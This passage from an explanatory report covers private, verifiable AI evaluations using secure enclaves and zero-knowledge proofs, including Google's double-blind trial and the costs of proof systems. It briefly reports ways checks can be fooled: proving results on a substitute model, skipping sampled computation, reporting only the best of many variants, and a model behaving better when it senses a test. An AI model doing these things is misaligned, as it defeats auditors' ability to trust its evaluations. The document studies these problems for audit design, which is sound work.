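In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the cost using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a public model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in an Amazon enclave without a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models. They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter to save memory.

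| | GPU, no enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Ordinary processor, enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 202 | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $0.12 | $2.61 | $5.80 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 58.9% | 52.6% | 51.4% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The enclave test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test, mainly because it ran on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, though it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. Their design also publishes the signed result, so a customer can later check that a service is running the model that passed the audit.

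### Google's enclave trial

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

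*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores or running times. It reports an overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which makes the chip. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Standard legal terms could save each pair of organizations from negotiating its own agreement.

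The trial relied heavily on trust in Google. An enclave is meant to be safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't conspire against its users. In this trial, Google was both the cloud operator and the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model's software from public components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. A neutral cloud company would be a better host for the evaluator, but Google would then have to put its model on another company's machines.

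The description of the trial may also leak a little information about the model's size. The machine had one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were in that memory and each parameter took two bytes, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters. At one byte each, the limit is 80 billion.

Enclaves can also have security flaws. WhatsApp uses AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process private messages with AI, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same model audit on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model. The largest models need many chips, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could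 reveal proprietary information about a model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a particular secret model scored 84% on a safety test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, set out the process:

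1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights. This *commitment* fixes which model the claim is about without revealing it.
2. It converts the model into a long series of arithmetic operations.
3. It runs the model on the test and records the answers.
4. For each answer, it generates a proof that the committed model gives that answer to that question.
5. It combines the proofs into one that reveals only the score. Publishing every answer would be cheaper, but a rival could train on the answers.
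6. Anyone can check the proof. A customer can later ask for proof that a particular reply came from the same model.

Checking a proof can take much less work than running the model. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. To check a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This check is much quicker than multiplying the tables again. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a false *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for some current systems. Proof systems combine related random checks with the commitment so that the verifier never needs to see the weights.

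Generating the proof takes the most computation. South and colleagues demonstrated their system only on small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters, took about 526 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPU systems are much faster. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), it rose 8.3-fold when the model became 104 times larger.

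At Solberg's speed, a test with 500 conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take about 13 hours to prove and cost $32, which many companies could afford. A million-token transcript of a long agent task would take more than six hours to prove even if the time per token stayed constant, and that time rises with the transcript's length. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens.

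*Sable* is not yet suitable for secret models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it handled a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. Each proof normally checks only the one token after a passage of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a conversation.

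Both systems also prove results about a slightly different model from the one customers use. Rounding in ordinary models can vary between machines, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer could therefore prove that the whole-number version refuses dangerous requests while the product sometimes behaves differently.

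*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random samples of the original model's computation, but at the default settings a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Song also warns that an honest provider occasionally can't produce a proof, and that these failures can leak information because they depend on hidden parts of the computation.

### What a correct result can reveal or miss

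These methods protect the inputs, but the output can still be a secret. An unreleased model's score on a hacking test is a capability secret however the companies compute it. They could reveal less by releasing only whether the score exceeded an agreed limit. Repeated queries can also reveal individual results. Someone who gets a model's score on 500 questions, and then on 499 of them, can work out whether it answered the omitted question correctly. In the Google trial, AVERI had to read full responses to grade them, and a large enough set of responses could be used to distill the model.

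A proof also doesn't show that the test was meaningful. In South and colleagues' method, the questions are public, so the developer could have trained the model on them. An enclave can keep the questions secret, but a developer could still test many models and report only the best. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. A proof for the top-scoring version would have been valid. Requiring the developer to commit to one model in advance would solve that problem, but the model might still behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested, as Apollo suspected of Astra.

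Causes and fixes are harder to share this way because they are explanations. Another developer could not have learned why GPT-4o became sycophantic from a total or a test score.

Once someone has explained a cause, however, companies can use these methods to check for it. Developers that know that scoring models sometimes read reasoning traces could use secret sharing to count the affected training episodes across the industry. OpenAI could also put its detector for this fault in an enclave and let a rival run its own training records through it. The rival would get a list of suspicious runs without seeing the detector, and OpenAI would not see the records. But the rival would still need someone to explain why those runs were unsafe and how to change its training.
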